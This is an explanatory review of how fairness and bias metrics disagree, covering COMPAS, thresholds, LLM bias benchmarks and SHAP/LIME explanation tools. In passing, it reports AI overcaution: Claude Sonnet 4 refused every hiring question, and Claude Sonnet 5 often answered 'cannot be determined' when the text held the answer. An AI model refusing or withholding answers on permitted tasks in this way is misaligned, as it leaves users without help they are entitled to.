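These results all concern exact equality, but auditors usually allow some tolerance. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) looked for models whose false positive rates, false negative rates and precision were all nearly equal across groups. With a small tolerance they found many, both in theory and on five real datasets, even where base rates differed moderately. Suppose the lender in the example above found a better model that approved only 14% of younger defaulters and changed nothing else. The groups would then differ by 0 points in true positive rate, 6 in false positive rate and 9 in precision, so all three metrics would pass with a tolerance of 10 points. But the ratio of selection rates would fall to 0.68, so demographic parity would fail by more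 than before.

Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version of their theorem. As the tolerance shrinks towards zero, the data must come closer to equal base rates or perfect prediction. A tolerance of 5 or 10 points still leaves plenty of room for unequal base rates and imperfect prediction.

### The COMPAS dispute

Matsui Smola and Smola trace this conflict to the 1960s and 1970s, when researchers found that several definitions of a fair educational or employment test were incompatible. It became widely known in 2016 through COMPAS, a tool that scores US defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica obtained scores from Broward County, Florida, and checked which of the defendants were arrested again within two years. The rates below come from the counts in ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, which treats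 scores of 5 and above as a prediction of reoffending.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate (arrested again) | 51% | 39% |
| Scored 5 or above | 59% | 35% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| True positive rate | 72% | 52% |
| Precision | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded from the false positive rates that the tool was biased against black defendants. Northpointe, the developer, pointed to the similar precision. *Response to ProPublica*, from equivant, which sells Northpointe's software, "unequivocally rejects" the conclusion of racial bias. Both sides' figures were correct, and Bellamy and colleagues describe the debate as fundamentally about which metric to use.

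Precision and the false positive rate matter to different people. A judge who sees a high score wants to know how likely the defendant is to reoffend, which precision measures, while a defendant who won't reoffend cares about the false positive rate, the chance of getting a high score anyway. ProPublica made this argument in its reply to Northpointe, contrasting the tool's customers with the defendants it misclassified.

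The identity shows how much of the gap comes from base rates. If COMPAS had had the same precision and true positive rate for black defendants as for white ones, the false positive rate would still have been 38% for black defendants, compared with 23% for white defendants. Chouldechova calculated that to close the gap while keeping precision equal, the tool would have to miss about 70% of black reoffenders, when it actually missed 28%. She suggests that it may sometimes be better to let precision differ, for instance by using a different cut-off for each group.

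Errors in the outcome data affect some metrics more than others. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that a mistake in building the two-year dataset left too many reoffenders in it, which raised the overall base rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The mistake hardly changed the false positive and false negative rates, because each is calculated only among people with the same outcome. Precision is calculated among everyone predicted to reoffend, whether or not they did, so it depends on the base rate. If the error rates stay the same, correcting the base rate would lower overall precision from 61% to about 52%.

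A harder problem is that the data record arrests rather than crimes. Chouldechova cites FBI figures that police cleared only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If police catch offenders from one group more often than from another, both sides' metrics could mislead. Only the selection rates would be unaffected, because they don't depend on the outcome.

### Moving the threshold

Most models produce a score, and whoever uses the model chooses the threshold that turns the score into a decision. Suppose another lender has a calibrated score with four values. Of 1,000 older applicants, 300 have a score of 0.9, 200 have 0.7, 200 have 0.3 and 300 have 0.1. For 1,000 younger applicants, the corresponding numbers are 50, 150, 350 and 450. The base rates are again 0.5 and 0.3.

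| Lender approves scores of | Ratio of selection rates | Larger gap in TPR or FPR | Gap in precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.17 | 39 points | 0 points |
| 0.7 and above | 0.40 | 32 points | 7 points |
| 0.3 and above | 0.79 | 9 points | 21 points |

With a tolerance of 10 points, the model passes predictive parity and fails equalised odds at a threshold of 0.7. At 0.3, with the same scores, it fails predictive parity and passes equalised odds. At 0.7, every approved applicant has a score of 0.9, so precision is the same in both groups. At 0.3, most of the approved younger applicants have a score of 0.3, while the largest share of the approved older applicants have 0.9, so precision differs even though each score means the same thing in both groups. The true and false positive rates converge between groups because the lender is closer to approving everyone, which would make both rates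 100% in each group.

Chouldechova found that COMPAS approximately satisfied predictive parity when the cut-off for the high-risk label was 5 or higher, but that error rates were unequal at every cut-off. When ProPublica raised the cut-off from 5 to 8, the false positive rate fell from 45% to 16% for Black defendants and from 23% to 5% for white defendants. The difference between the two rates roughly halved, from about 21 percentage points to 11, but their ratio rose from about 2 to 3.

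An audit therefore applies only to the threshold it used. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) uses a threshold of 0.5, which is the best choice when scores are accurate probabilities and both kinds of error are equally harmful. A lender that loses more on a default than it earns on a good loan should use a higher threshold, so it would reject some applicants whom an audit at 0.5 counts as approved.

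### How many different answers do the metrics give?

AIF360 offers dozens of metrics, but many overlap. *Fair Enough* (Majumder, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2021) examined how many are distinct. They computed 26 metrics for logistic regression models on seven datasets, with and without two methods of reducing bias, and repeated each run 25 times on different splits of the data. They then grouped the metrics whose values rose and fell together into seven clusters. They recommend deciding which kinds of fairness matter and testing one metric from each relevant cluster.

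They also labelled each metric's result fair or unfair, counting a difference as fair if it was between −0.1 and 0.1 and a ratio as fair if it was between 0.8 and 1.2. The share of the 26 metrics with an unfair result ranged from 23% on a dataset of students' grades to 77% on one of Titanic passengers. On most datasets, an analyst could therefore find metrics to support either conclusion.

Some of this disagreement comes from the cut-offs. One metric, the coefficient of variation, is twice the square root of another, an inequality index, so the two contain the same information. On a German credit dataset, the index was 0.076, which passes, and the coefficient was 0.55, which fails. The same split occurred on five of the seven datasets. On the student data, the difference in selection rates passed while the ratio of the same rates failed.

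The count of seven is uncertain too. One cluster contains only the overall selection rate, which doesn't compare groups and so isn't a fairness metric. The table of verdicts also has at least one error. On the German data, it lists the gap in true positive rates as fair and the gap in false negative rates as unfair, but those two gaps are always the same size. The clusters may not carry over to other data either, since *FairGridSearch* (2024) found that the correlations between fairness metrics varied substantially across datasets.

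The largest problem with the advice is that a model can pass one metric and fail another even when the two metrics move together. Majumder and colleagues' biggest cluster contains the gap in selection rates and the gaps in true and false positive rates. In the example of older and younger applicants, the gap in selection rates is 12 points and the other two gaps are zero. An auditor who tested only one metric from that cluster could pass or fail the model, depending on the metric.

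### An index of disagreement

Alsayed (2026), in *When Fairness Metrics Disagree*, proposes a single number for how much metrics conflict, the Fairness Disagreement Index. He tested it on FaceNet, a face recognition model that judges whether two photographs show the same person. The photographs had no demographic labels, so he grouped people by the initials of their names: A to F, G to L, M to R and S to Z. The experiment can therefore test the index but reveals nothing about demographic bias. These are the results he presents as representative:

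| Group | Accuracy | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| B | 0.88 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| C | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| D | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.06 |

All three metrics rank the groups in the same order, with A treated best and D worst, so a measure of disagreement should be close to zero.

To compute the index, Alsayed rescales each metric so that its lowest value across the groups becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1. For each pair of metrics, he averages the absolute difference between the two rescaled values across the groups, then does the same with the groups' ranks. The index is the mean of these two figures, averaged over all the pairs. Because high accuracy is good but a high error rate is bad, the result depends on whether accuracy is reversed first, which Alsayed doesn't specify.

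| Pair | Value and rank differences, accuracy not reversed | Value and rank differences, accuracy reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and false positive rate | 0.71 and 2 | 0.05 and 0 |
| Accuracy and false negative rate | 0.69 and 2 | 0.02 and 0 |
| False positive and false negative rates | 0.05 and 0 | 0.05 and 0 |
| Index | 0.91 | 0.02 |

If accuracy isn't reversed, almost the whole index comes from accuracy falling as errors rise. Alsayed reports values of 1.10 to 1.14 for FaceNet across a range of thresholds, and about 1 for a second model, and concludes that disagreement is substantial. He attributes the rank component's constancy across thresholds to fundamental differences between the metrics, but unreversed accuracy would produce the same pattern. Some of the reported disagreement could still be real, because the two error rates may order the groups differently at other thresholds,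 but it can't be separated from the artefact using the published figures.

The table's accuracy, FPR and FNR columns also can't all describe the same decisions. Accuracy is a weighted average of 1 − FPR and 1 − FNR, so group A's accuracy should be between 0.95 and 0.97, not 0.90. The accuracies listed for the other three groups are too low as well.

Anyone who measures disagreement between metrics should first score them all in the same direction, for instance by replacing accuracy with the overall error rate. Majumder and colleagues instead ignored the sign of each correlation. This prevents accuracy and error from appearing to disagree, but it also puts two metrics in the same cluster if one reliably gets worse as the other improves.

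## Do bias tests for language models agree on which model is more biased?

Fairness metrics for classifiers use a table of decisions about people in known groups. A general-purpose language model usually has no such table, because it produces text and there is often no true outcome to compare the text with. Researchers instead give the model a task in which a stereotype could influence the result, such as answering questions, describing people, working out whom a pronoun refers to, or choosing between job candidates.

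Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking*, ran ten bias tests on ten leading models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3.2. They cite a 2022 study by Delobelle and others, which found that fairness measures based on embeddings, a model's internal representations of words, correlate poorly with one another and with the model's behaviour. Their own study covers only behaviour, using tests rebuilt from published designs with 268 items about gender and work. They converted the answers to a common score, which is positive if a model favours men or follows the stereotype and negative if it favours women. On the hiring test, a model that always picked the woman would score −1.

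| Test | What the model does | Average score | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked Personas | Describes an imagined person | +0.57 | 0.39 |
| WinoBias | Works out whom a pronoun refers to | +0.27 | 0.57 |
| OpinionQA | Answers an opinion survey about work | +0.19 | 0.04 |
| Discrim-Eval | Makes yes-or-no decisions about people with male or female names | 0.00 | None |
| BOLD | Continues a text | −0.04 | None |
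| Reference Letters | Writes letters of recommendation | −0.04 | None |
| Hiring | Picks one of two equal candidates | −0.37 | 0.56 |
| BiasLab | Agrees or disagrees with mirrored statements | −0.38 | 0.11 |
| BBQ | Answers questions that lack the necessary information | Near 0 | None |
| BiasAsker | Compares two groups | Near 0 | 0.39 |

Reliability here means how similarly two halves of a test score the ten models, adjusted to the test's full length. A value of 1 is perfect, and "none" means the result was negative. BiasAsker's reliability of 0.39 comes almost entirely from one unusual model, Gemini 3 Flash.

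### Which tests detect bias?

Guey and colleagues report that the first eight tests all detect gender bias, with 95% intervals above zero. But they measure the size of the bias by averaging the absolute values of the models' scores. Like Fairlearn's largest gap, that average would be above zero by chance alone, so an interval above zero is weak evidence of bias.

The sign of the scores is more informative. The average score kept its sign in at least 95% of resamples of the items for Marked Personas, WinoBias, OpinionQA, Hiring and BiasLab. For Discrim-Eval and Reference Letters, it did so in only about half, so their results could be noise. BOLD's sign was fairly stable, but its score was tiny.

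BBQ and BiasAsker are saturated, which means that nearly all the models now give the neutral answer. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 (June 2026) gives an example from BBQ, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering. A 78-year-old and a 22-year-old organise a book club, and the question is which of them was forgetful. The text doesn't provide the answer, so the correct response is "unknown". *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Language Models* (2026) gives a formula for the bias score on such questions, which simplifies to

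(stereotyped answers − anti-stereotyped answers) / all answers

A model that answers "unknown" to 98 of 100 questions scores only 0.02 (2%), even if it follows the stereotype on the other two. The five Claude models in Anthropic's comparison gave the neutral answer to between 97.5% and 100% of the ambiguous questions, and their bias scores ranged from 0.01% to 1.41%.

A model can also have a bias score near zero and still be too cautious. BBQ has a second version of each question, in which the text gives the answer. Claude Sonnet 5 got 72.4% of these right, compared with 88.1% for the older Sonnet 4.6, almost entirely because Sonnet 5 chose "cannot be determined" when the text gave the answer.

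BBQ is still widely used. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) examined eleven commercial model releases from April 2025 to March 2026. The few that reported a bias benchmark used BBQ accuracy, alone or with one other test.

### How closely do the rankings match?

Guey and colleagues ranked the models on each test from least to most biased, again ignoring the sign. They left out the two saturated tests and Claude Sonnet 4, which refused every hiring question. They then calculated Kendall's W, which measures how closely several rankings agree, from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings.

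The calculation adds up each model's ranks across the tests. With eight tests and nine models, perfect agreement would give totals of 8, 16, 24 and so on up to 72. If high ranks on some tests fully cancelled low ranks on others, every total would be 40. The formula is

W = 12S / [m²(n³ − n)]

where m is the number of tests, n is the number of models, and S is the sum of the squared differences between the totals and their average. In the published scores, the totals run only from 31 for GPT-5.2 to 47 for Gemini 3 Flash. S is 270, so W is 0.07. Random rankings would give about 0.12 on average, and 83% of them would match or exceed the observed value (p = 0.83). Removing BiasLab, which the researchers designed themselves, raises W only to 0.08.

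### Noise or different kinds of bias?

Noisy tests can disagree even when they measure the same thing, so this result doesn't show that the tests measure different things. The expected correlation between two tests is at most about √(r₁ × r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are their reliabilities. For Marked Personas and BiasLab, this limit is √(0.39 × 0.11), or 0.21. The limit averages about 0.10 across all 28 pairs of tests, counting negative reliabilities as zero, but statistical significance required an average correlation of about 0.12 between the rankings. Eight tests this noisy would probably have missed significance even if they all measured exactly the same bias.

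Guey and colleagues tried to determine whether the tests disagree because the leading models are too alike to rank or because the tests measure different things. They added six older or smaller models, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3.2 3B, since a more varied group should be easier to rank. Reliability rose from 0.39 to 0.71 for Marked Personas, from 0.11 to 0.22 for BiasLab and from 0.04 to 0.13 for OpinionQA. However, agreement between the tests did not improve. W was 0.13 for all sixteen models and 0.11 for the six weaker ones alone, and neither value is distinguishable from chance. The researchers conclude that the tests probably measure different things, though they don't call this proof.

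In the control, the researchers didn't run Hiring or WinoBias, their two most reliable tests, on the weaker models. Reference Letters and Discrim-Eval still had negative reliability, and the limit on the correlation between BiasLab and OpinionQA was still only 0.17. Agreement might therefore have stayed hard to detect even if all the tests measured the same bias, which weakens the control.

Each test had only 12 to 40 items, and more items would reduce the noise. The researchers estimate that reaching a reliability of 0.8 would take about 38 items for Hiring, 248 for Marked Personas and 1,000 for BiasLab. These estimates are rough because they are based on very uncertain reliabilities.

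### What does "more biased" mean?

Some of the disagreement comes from ignoring the sign of the scores. The table shows four models' scores on the three most reliable tests, excluding BiasAsker, which is saturated.

| Model | Marked Personas | WinoBias | Hiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.16 | 0.11 | −0.62 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.56 | 0.18 | −0.83 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.63 | 0.35 | 0.06 |
| Mistral Large | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.00 |

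Of the nine ranked models, Mistral Large is the most biased on Marked Personas and WinoBias but the least biased on Hiring. Yet on all three tests it is among the models that favour men most, or women least. Ranking the nine models from most female-favouring to most male-favouring gives correlations of 0.47 to 0.54 between the tests. Ranking them by the size of their bias, regardless of which gender it favours, gives a correlation of about −0.6 between Hiring and each of the other two.

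This is only weak evidence of agreement, because it comes from nine models and three tests picked after the results were known. Ranking the models by signed scores across all eight tests gave a W of 0.21 (p = 0.09). Guey and colleagues discount this figure because it reflects how far models favour women, not how biased they are. That makes sense for an auditor who considers bias in either direction equally bad, but one worried specifically about discrimination against women would need the signed ranking.

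### The direction depends on the task

The average scores also differ in direction. The models followed male stereotypes when they described people or interpreted pronouns, but favoured women when they had to choose a candidate. Guey and colleagues attribute this to the test format: models still follow stereotypes by default, but overcorrect when forced to choose. Discrim-Eval doesn't fit this pattern, since it also involves decisions but showed no direction. The researchers also designed both of the tests in which models favoured women, Hiring and BiasLab.

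The researchers found a similar split for class bias. The models chose the working-class candidate in 273 of 278 hiring decisions, but their descriptions of people mildly followed class stereotypes. The tests again ranked the models inconsistently (W = 0.10, p = 0.82). The split did not hold for age, where the models favoured younger candidates on the hiring test but corrected for the stereotype on BiasLab. The age rankings agreed more than expected by chance (W = 0.32, p = 0.012), but the agreement was no longer significant when the researchers excluded tests on which the models barely differed.

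Independent evidence suggests that the direction of a model's bias depends on the task. Weeber, Hinz and colleagues (2026), in *Social Bias or Social Desirability?*, gave eleven openly available models and about 500 people per task the same short descriptions to rate. In one task, the models and people rated how likely they would be, as a landlord, to invite an applicant to a viewing. On a five-point scale, people rated trans women 0.21 points lower than men. A small Mistral model trained to follow instructions rated them 0.15 points higher, but its answers to BBQ's ambiguous questions followed stereotypes about gender identity.

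Two scorers can give opposite results even on the same text. When Weeber and colleagues had models continue passages about Americans, the passages about African Americans scored higher than those about European Americans for toxic language on one automatic scorer and for positive sentiment on another. The researchers suspect that explicit words such as "trans" trigger the socially acceptable behaviour that models learn in training, but they didn't test this directly. Their tasks also cover similar but not identical groups.

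By contrast, an earlier study of 12 models found that they consistently tended to favour women across a broader set of tests, according to *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous* (2026). The overall direction of bias that a study finds may therefore depend on which tests it includes.

### Evidence from more models

Desai and colleagues compared 53 models, which avoids the problem of a small sample, using up to 1,000 items per benchmark. They also found that rankings on different bias benchmarks often correlate weakly. The rankings varied more with the benchmark's design than with the group it was about. A benchmark's ranking for gender bias was much closer to its own ranking for racial bias than to another benchmark's ranking for gender bias, with an average difference in correlation of 0.72.

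This supports the view that bias tests measure different things more strongly than the control with six weaker models does. Desai and colleagues found that BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. A model can get a BBQ question wrong because it is biased or because it reasons badly. But Desai and colleagues tested models ranging from very small to very large and didn't adjust for general ability, so reasoning may matter less when all the models are strong. They caution that weak correlations between bias tests don't make the tests bad, since bias may have several dimensions.

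A smaller study, *Are Bias Evaluation Methods Biased?* (Berrayana, Rooney and colleagues, 2025), shows how individual scoring decisions can change a ranking. It compared five models using BBQ accuracy, another model's judgements, and the sentiment of generated text. On nationality bias, Llama 3.1 8B ranked last on BBQ but second in the other model's judgements. One BBQ question describes a British guest who was "super rude" at a party and asks who is a rude guest. Llama replied that this was "not answerable", which BBQ counts as an error, although one incident may not make someone a rude person.

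The judge could be inconsistent too. On a question about why men are obsessed with sports, it rated one model's answer, "They are competitive", as unbiased, but rated a longer answer about historical, social and psychological factors as biased. The judge, Llama 3.1 70B, was also one of the five models in the ranking.

### What a common library can repair

*FairLMs* (Zhang, Larionov and colleagues, 2026) presents a library of 33 bias metrics for language models. Each metric has stated requirements for model architecture, access to the model and form of data, which the library checks before running the metric. It should therefore catch an attempt to use a metric that needs word probabilities on a model that returns only text.

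The library also saves the settings, the library version and a digital fingerprint of the data with each result, so two teams that get different scores from the same metric can check whether they ran it the same way. It has 14 further checks for problems in the datasets and scoring tools, such as unrepresentative data. These could help a team investigate why a toxicity scorer and a sentiment scorer disagree about which model is more biased.

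The library can't make tests that measure different behaviours agree. A hiring test and a pronoun test could both meet all their declared requirements and still rank two models differently, because those requirements cover what a metric needs to run, not which kind of bias matters to the user. A compatible metric may also have too few test items to tell two similar models apart.

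## How often do SHAP, LIME and other explanation methods disagree?

SHAP and LIME can seem to agree closely or hardly at all about the same model, depending on how agreement is measured. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, compared the two methods on a credit model with 17 inputs. Eight inputs appeared in both methods' top ten, but only one appeared in both top threes.

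### What data scientists count as disagreement

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* begins with interviews of 25 data scientists at three US technology and finance companies, 84% of whom had encountered conflicting explanations. Krishna and colleagues released the study in 2022, and the figures here come from the revised version published in a journal in 2024. They recruited participants mainly through the companies' explainable machine learning groups, and 22 of the 25 almost always ran more than one method on the same prediction. The 84% figure therefore describes heavy users of these methods, not data scientists in general.

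Almost all of them (24) said that raw scores from different methods are not comparable, so they didn't count a difference in the numbers alone as a disagreement. They saw a disagreement when the methods put different inputs at the top of the list (21 people), gave an input opposite signs (19), ranked the top inputs in a different order (18), or reversed the order of two inputs of interest, such as salary and credit score (16). One person had seen a past bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

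Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. Suppose two methods explain the same loan decision, made by a model with six inputs. A minus sign means the input lowered the applicant's score.

| Rank | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Debt (−15) | Debt (−0.30) |
| 2 | Late payments (−9) | Time in job (+0.20) |
| 3 | Income (+6) | Income (−0.15) |
| 4 | Savings (−4) | Late payments (−0.10) |
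| 5 | Time in job (+2) | Savings (−0.05) |
| 6 | Age (−1) | Age (+0.02) |

The first four measures use only the top inputs on each list, in this case the top four. The last two use every input, or any set the user picks.

| Measure | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Inputs in both top fours | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| Rank agreement | Inputs in the same position in both top fours | 2/4 = 0.50 |
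| Sign agreement | Inputs in both top fours with the same sign | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| Signed rank agreement | Inputs with the same position and the same sign | 1/4 = 0.25 |
| Rank correlation | Similarity of the two orderings | 0.60 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Pairs of inputs that both methods put in the same order | 11/15 = 0.73 |

Debt, late payments and income are in both methods' top four features. Debt ranks first and income third in both, but income raised the score according to method A and lowered it according to method B. An analyst could report 75% agreement by counting the shared features, or 25% by counting only debt, the one feature that also matches in rank and direction.

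Two unrelated rankings would also score differently on each measure. If both methods ranked n inputs at random, any given position would hold the same input with probability 1/n. On average, the methods would share k/n of their top k inputs, put half of all pairs in the same order, and have a rank correlation of zero.

One of the main datasets in Krishna and colleagues' study has only seven inputs. They compared the top five and treated any feature agreement below 0.75 as a non-trivial disagreement. Random rankings would average 5/7, or 0.71, and could never score below 0.6, because two lists of five drawn from seven inputs must share at least three. Feature agreement and pairwise agreement tended to be higher than the other measures on this dataset, but chance alone would produce the same pattern, so it isn't evidence that the methods mostly agree about which inputs matter.

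### Six methods on tables, text and images

Krishna and colleagues tested LIME and KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP that works with any model and estimates Shapley values from a sample of input combinations. They also tested four gradient methods: the plain gradient, the gradient multiplied by the input's value, integrated gradients, and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over many slightly altered copies of the case. Little of the disagreement should be random, because for the sampling-based methods they either increased the number of samples until the explanations stopped changing much or used far more samples than earlier work recommended.

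The seven-input dataset came from COMPAS. The researchers trained a neural network to reproduce the tool's label of high or low risk, then used six methods to explain the network's predictions for 1,198 defendants. Of the 15 possible pairs of methods, 14 had a negative rank correlation for multiple defendants. Almost any two methods can therefore rank the inputs in roughly opposite orders for the same person, but this doesn't mean that they usually do.

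Some pairs of methods agreed far better than others. The plain gradient closely matched SmoothGrad, and gradient times input closely matched integrated gradients, on every measure and model the researchers tried. Pairs that mixed the two groups consistently agreed less, because the first two methods estimate slopes and the other two estimate contributions.

The methods also agreed more on the most important inputs than on the rest. Rank agreement at k, the average rate at which the first k positions match, fell as the researchers raised k, so the lower positions must have matched less often.

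Agreement was much lower on text. The text model sorted news items into four topics, with each word as an input. The researchers compared the top 11 words, about a quarter of an average item. Rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods, although random rankings of 44 words would score only about 0.02. Feature agreement reached 0.61 for the plain gradient and gradient times input, compared with 0.25 by chance. LIME's average rank correlation with the other five methods was 0.27, and KernelSHAP's was 0.11.

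Rank agreement can be zero even when two lists of 11 words share ten of them. This happens if one method puts a new word first and otherwise keeps the other's order, because every later word moves down one place. Krishna and colleagues also tried a weighted version that gives partial credit when a word's positions in the two lists are close. It would score this example at 0.83, and it showed more agreement than the unweighted version on the COMPAS data.

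On photographs, the methods ranged from strong agreement to almost none. LIME and KernelSHAP scored whole regions of each image, such as a dog or the background, and their rank correlation was 0.90. Their signed rank agreement, the strictest of the six measures, was 0.82. The gradient methods scored individual pixels, and the rank correlation between two of them, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, was 0.001.

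Krishna and colleagues suggest that disagreement may depend on whether a method scores regions or pixels. This is plausible, because an image usually contains only a few labelled regions but tens of thousands of pixels, and neighbouring pixels are nearly interchangeable. But the methods that scored regions were different from those that scored pixels, so the methods themselves could also explain the difference. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad also disagreed on the COMPAS data, which contain no pixels. The comparison between text and tables has a similar weakness, since the text model differed in design and had several times as many inputs. The study shows that agreement on one kind of data is a poor guide to agreement on another, but it doesn't establish how much of the difference is due to the data.

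### How people choose between conflicting explanations

In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people pairs of explanations for the COMPAS network. Thirteen were graduate students or postdoctoral researchers, and 12 worked in industry. Of the 25, 12 had also taken part in the interviews. Each person saw five pairs and said, for each one, how much the two explanations agreed and which they would rely on.

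Participants said that the explanations mostly or completely disagreed in 68% of their responses. The researchers selected the examples, so this figure doesn't estimate how often people would see disagreement in practice. It's unclear how they selected them, because the main text says that they chose cases with high disagreement, but an appendix says that they chose the case with the highest rank correlation for each pair of methods.

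When participants saw a disagreement, they answered "it depends" 38% of the time. Otherwise, they often chose KernelSHAP (in 66.7% of the disagreements that involved it) and rarely chose gradient times input (7.0%). The preference for SHAP was stronger in industry (80%) than among academics (60%).

Few of the participants' reasons concerned whether the explanation was accurate for the case in front of them. In 33% of cases they preferred one method's theory or its more recent publication, and in 23% they said that LIME and SHAP are the usual choice for tabular data. In another 32% they picked the explanation that better matched their intuition, which can be risky when the purpose is to find faults in a model. One participant noticed that gradient times input gave weight only to age and race, and thought this could be a sign of bias in the data. Someone who expects prior convictions to matter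 most might reject that explanation as implausible and miss a real problem.

The researchers also asked participants how they resolve such conflicts in their own work. Of the 25 participants, 14 said they encountered disagreements. Seven of these relied on personal rules, such as "picking their favorite algorithm", five had no clear method, and only two said they would measure how well each explanation matched the model. The researchers report that 86% used ad hoc rules or didn't know what to do, but that is a share of the 14, not of all participants.

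### Commercial tools on the same credit models

Lenders often buy explanation software instead of running open-source packages. In *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2023) gave seven companies the same credit models and compared their results with those of open-source tools. FinRegLab, a non-profit research organisation, collaborated on the study with researchers at Stanford's business school. The simpler models, a logistic regression and a small neural network, used a small number of inputs from real US credit reports (44 in the logistic regression). The complex models, an XGBoost model and a larger neural network, used hundreds.

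The first task came from US law, which requires a lender to give a refused applicant the principal reasons, normally no more than four. Tools from five companies and four open-source tools each named the four inputs that counted most against each of 3,000 refused applicants. Six of the nine tools used SHAP and three used LIME. Four of the SHAP tools listed the inputs with the largest positive scores, the ones that most raised the predicted risk of default. The table shows how many of the four reasons two tools shared on average.

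| Pair of tools | Logistic regression | Complex models |
|---|---|---|
| Two SHAP tools that list the largest positive scores | 2.38 | 1.79 |
| Any two SHAP tools | 2.40 | 1.29 |
| A SHAP tool and a LIME tool | 1.33 | 0.35 |
| Two LIME tools | 1.14 | 0.31 |
| All pairs | 1.76 | 0.74 |

The third row isn't in the published tables but follows from the other averages. For the complex models, an applicant given explanations by both a SHAP tool and a LIME tool would usually find no reason in common. All the figures are still well above chance, since two random lists of four would share about 0.36 inputs on average when drawn from 44, and less than 0.1 when drawn from several hundred.

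Tools that used the same method also disagreed. Two LIME tools had even less in common than a LIME tool and a SHAP tool did. One reason may be that two of the three LIME tools ranked inputs by the size of their scores and ignored the sign. Two of the six SHAP tools also ignored the sign. Such a tool can list an input that helped the applicant as a reason for refusal.

Blattner and colleagues then tested fidelity, or how well the reasons matched what the model does. In one test, they looked for another applicant with nearly the same values for the four named inputs. If those inputs account for the refusal, the model should refuse the second applicant too. In the other test, they improved the four inputs and measured the change in the predicted risk of default.

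| | SHAP, largest positive scores | LIME | Random inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar applicants approved, logistic regression | 9% | 18% | 27% |
| Similar applicants approved, complex models | 4% | 28% | 33% |
| Change in predicted risk, logistic regression | −7 points | −12 points | +1 point |
| Change in predicted risk, complex models | −4 points | +1 point | 0 points |

On the complex models, the SHAP tools clearly outperformed the LIME tools, which did little better than random. On the logistic regression, the two tests favoured different methods. The LIME results include the tools that ignored signs, so they may understate what LIME can do. Nobody knows the true reasons for these models' decisions, so the tests can show that one list does better than another but not that it is right.

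For the second task, companies and open-source tools named the ten inputs that contributed most to differences between demographic groups in a model's predictions. Tools that used SHAP agreed with each other less than they agreed with the open-source tools that used LIME or permutation importance, a method that shuffles one input's values and measures how much accuracy falls. On the complex models, two SHAP tools shared an average of 2.1 of their ten inputs, while a SHAP tool and one of these other tools shared 2.9. On the simpler models, the figures were 5.5 and 6.3. Most of the tools combined an importance score with the input's correlation with group membership, which may have made their lists more alike.

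Three other tools didn't use importance scores. One relied on a separate model that predicted people's group. On the simpler models, these three shared only 0.7 inputs out of ten with one another, while random lists would share about two. They also did badly on fidelity. The researchers resampled the data so that a named input had the same distribution in both groups, then checked whether the ratio of the groups' approval rates improved. Inputs named by the SHAP tools improved the ratio by 17 points on average and beat random inputs 98% of the time. Inputs named by the three tools without importance scores improved it by 6 points on average and beat random inputs 19% of the time.

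Blattner and colleagues conclude that high-fidelity tools tend to agree. On the complex models, the best tools for this task shared 5.7 inputs out of ten, against 0.9 for the worst. But the top group contained only three tools, and some of this agreement is to be expected, because tools that score well on the same test have probably found inputs that the test rewards.

The third task was to name the ten inputs that most influence a model's predictions overall, which a bank needs to know to manage the risk of relying on the model. A response passed the fidelity test if improving its ten inputs lowered the predicted risk more than improving ten random inputs or ten closely correlated ones. Of the 16 SHAP responses, 14 passed. The permutation tools did well on the logistic regression, but only one of the three passed on each complex model.

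### Does it matter if the inputs are nearly the same?

Two tools might name different inputs that carry much the same information. For example, a complex credit model might include separate inputs for mortgage payments that were 30, 60 and 90 days late, and a refused applicant might not care which of them a lender mentions. Blattner and colleagues report that grouping such inputs, or allowing for correlations between them, removes much of the disagreement between high-fidelity tools.

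How much explanation tools agree on the reasons given to refused applicants depends heavily on how broadly those reasons are grouped. The four best SHAP tools shared 1.79 of four reasons on average for the complex models. When the inputs were sorted into 14 categories, such as loan balance or severe delinquency, the tools shared 2.25, so the grouping removed only about a fifth of the disagreement. They shared 3.10 when there were just four categories, based on the type of loan. But categories that broad would make even unrelated lists look alike, and "something about your credit cards" tells an applicant very little.

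The averages for the four broad categories also contain an error. On the complex models, the published average for all pairs of tools is 3.51 shared reasons, but SHAP pairs average 2.77 and LIME pairs 2.41. The remaining pairs, each with one SHAP and one LIME tool, would have to average about 4.3 shared reasons to produce that figure, and the maximum is four. The figures for the narrower categories don't have this problem.

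Correlations between the inputs show a similar pattern. Inputs that two of the best SHAP tools put in the same position had an average correlation of 45 out of 100 on the complex models, compared with 17 for random pairs of inputs and 13 for inputs that two LIME tools put in the same position. Near-duplicate inputs therefore explain some of the disagreement between the SHAP tools but apparently none of the disagreement between the LIME tools.

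### Comparisons from 2026

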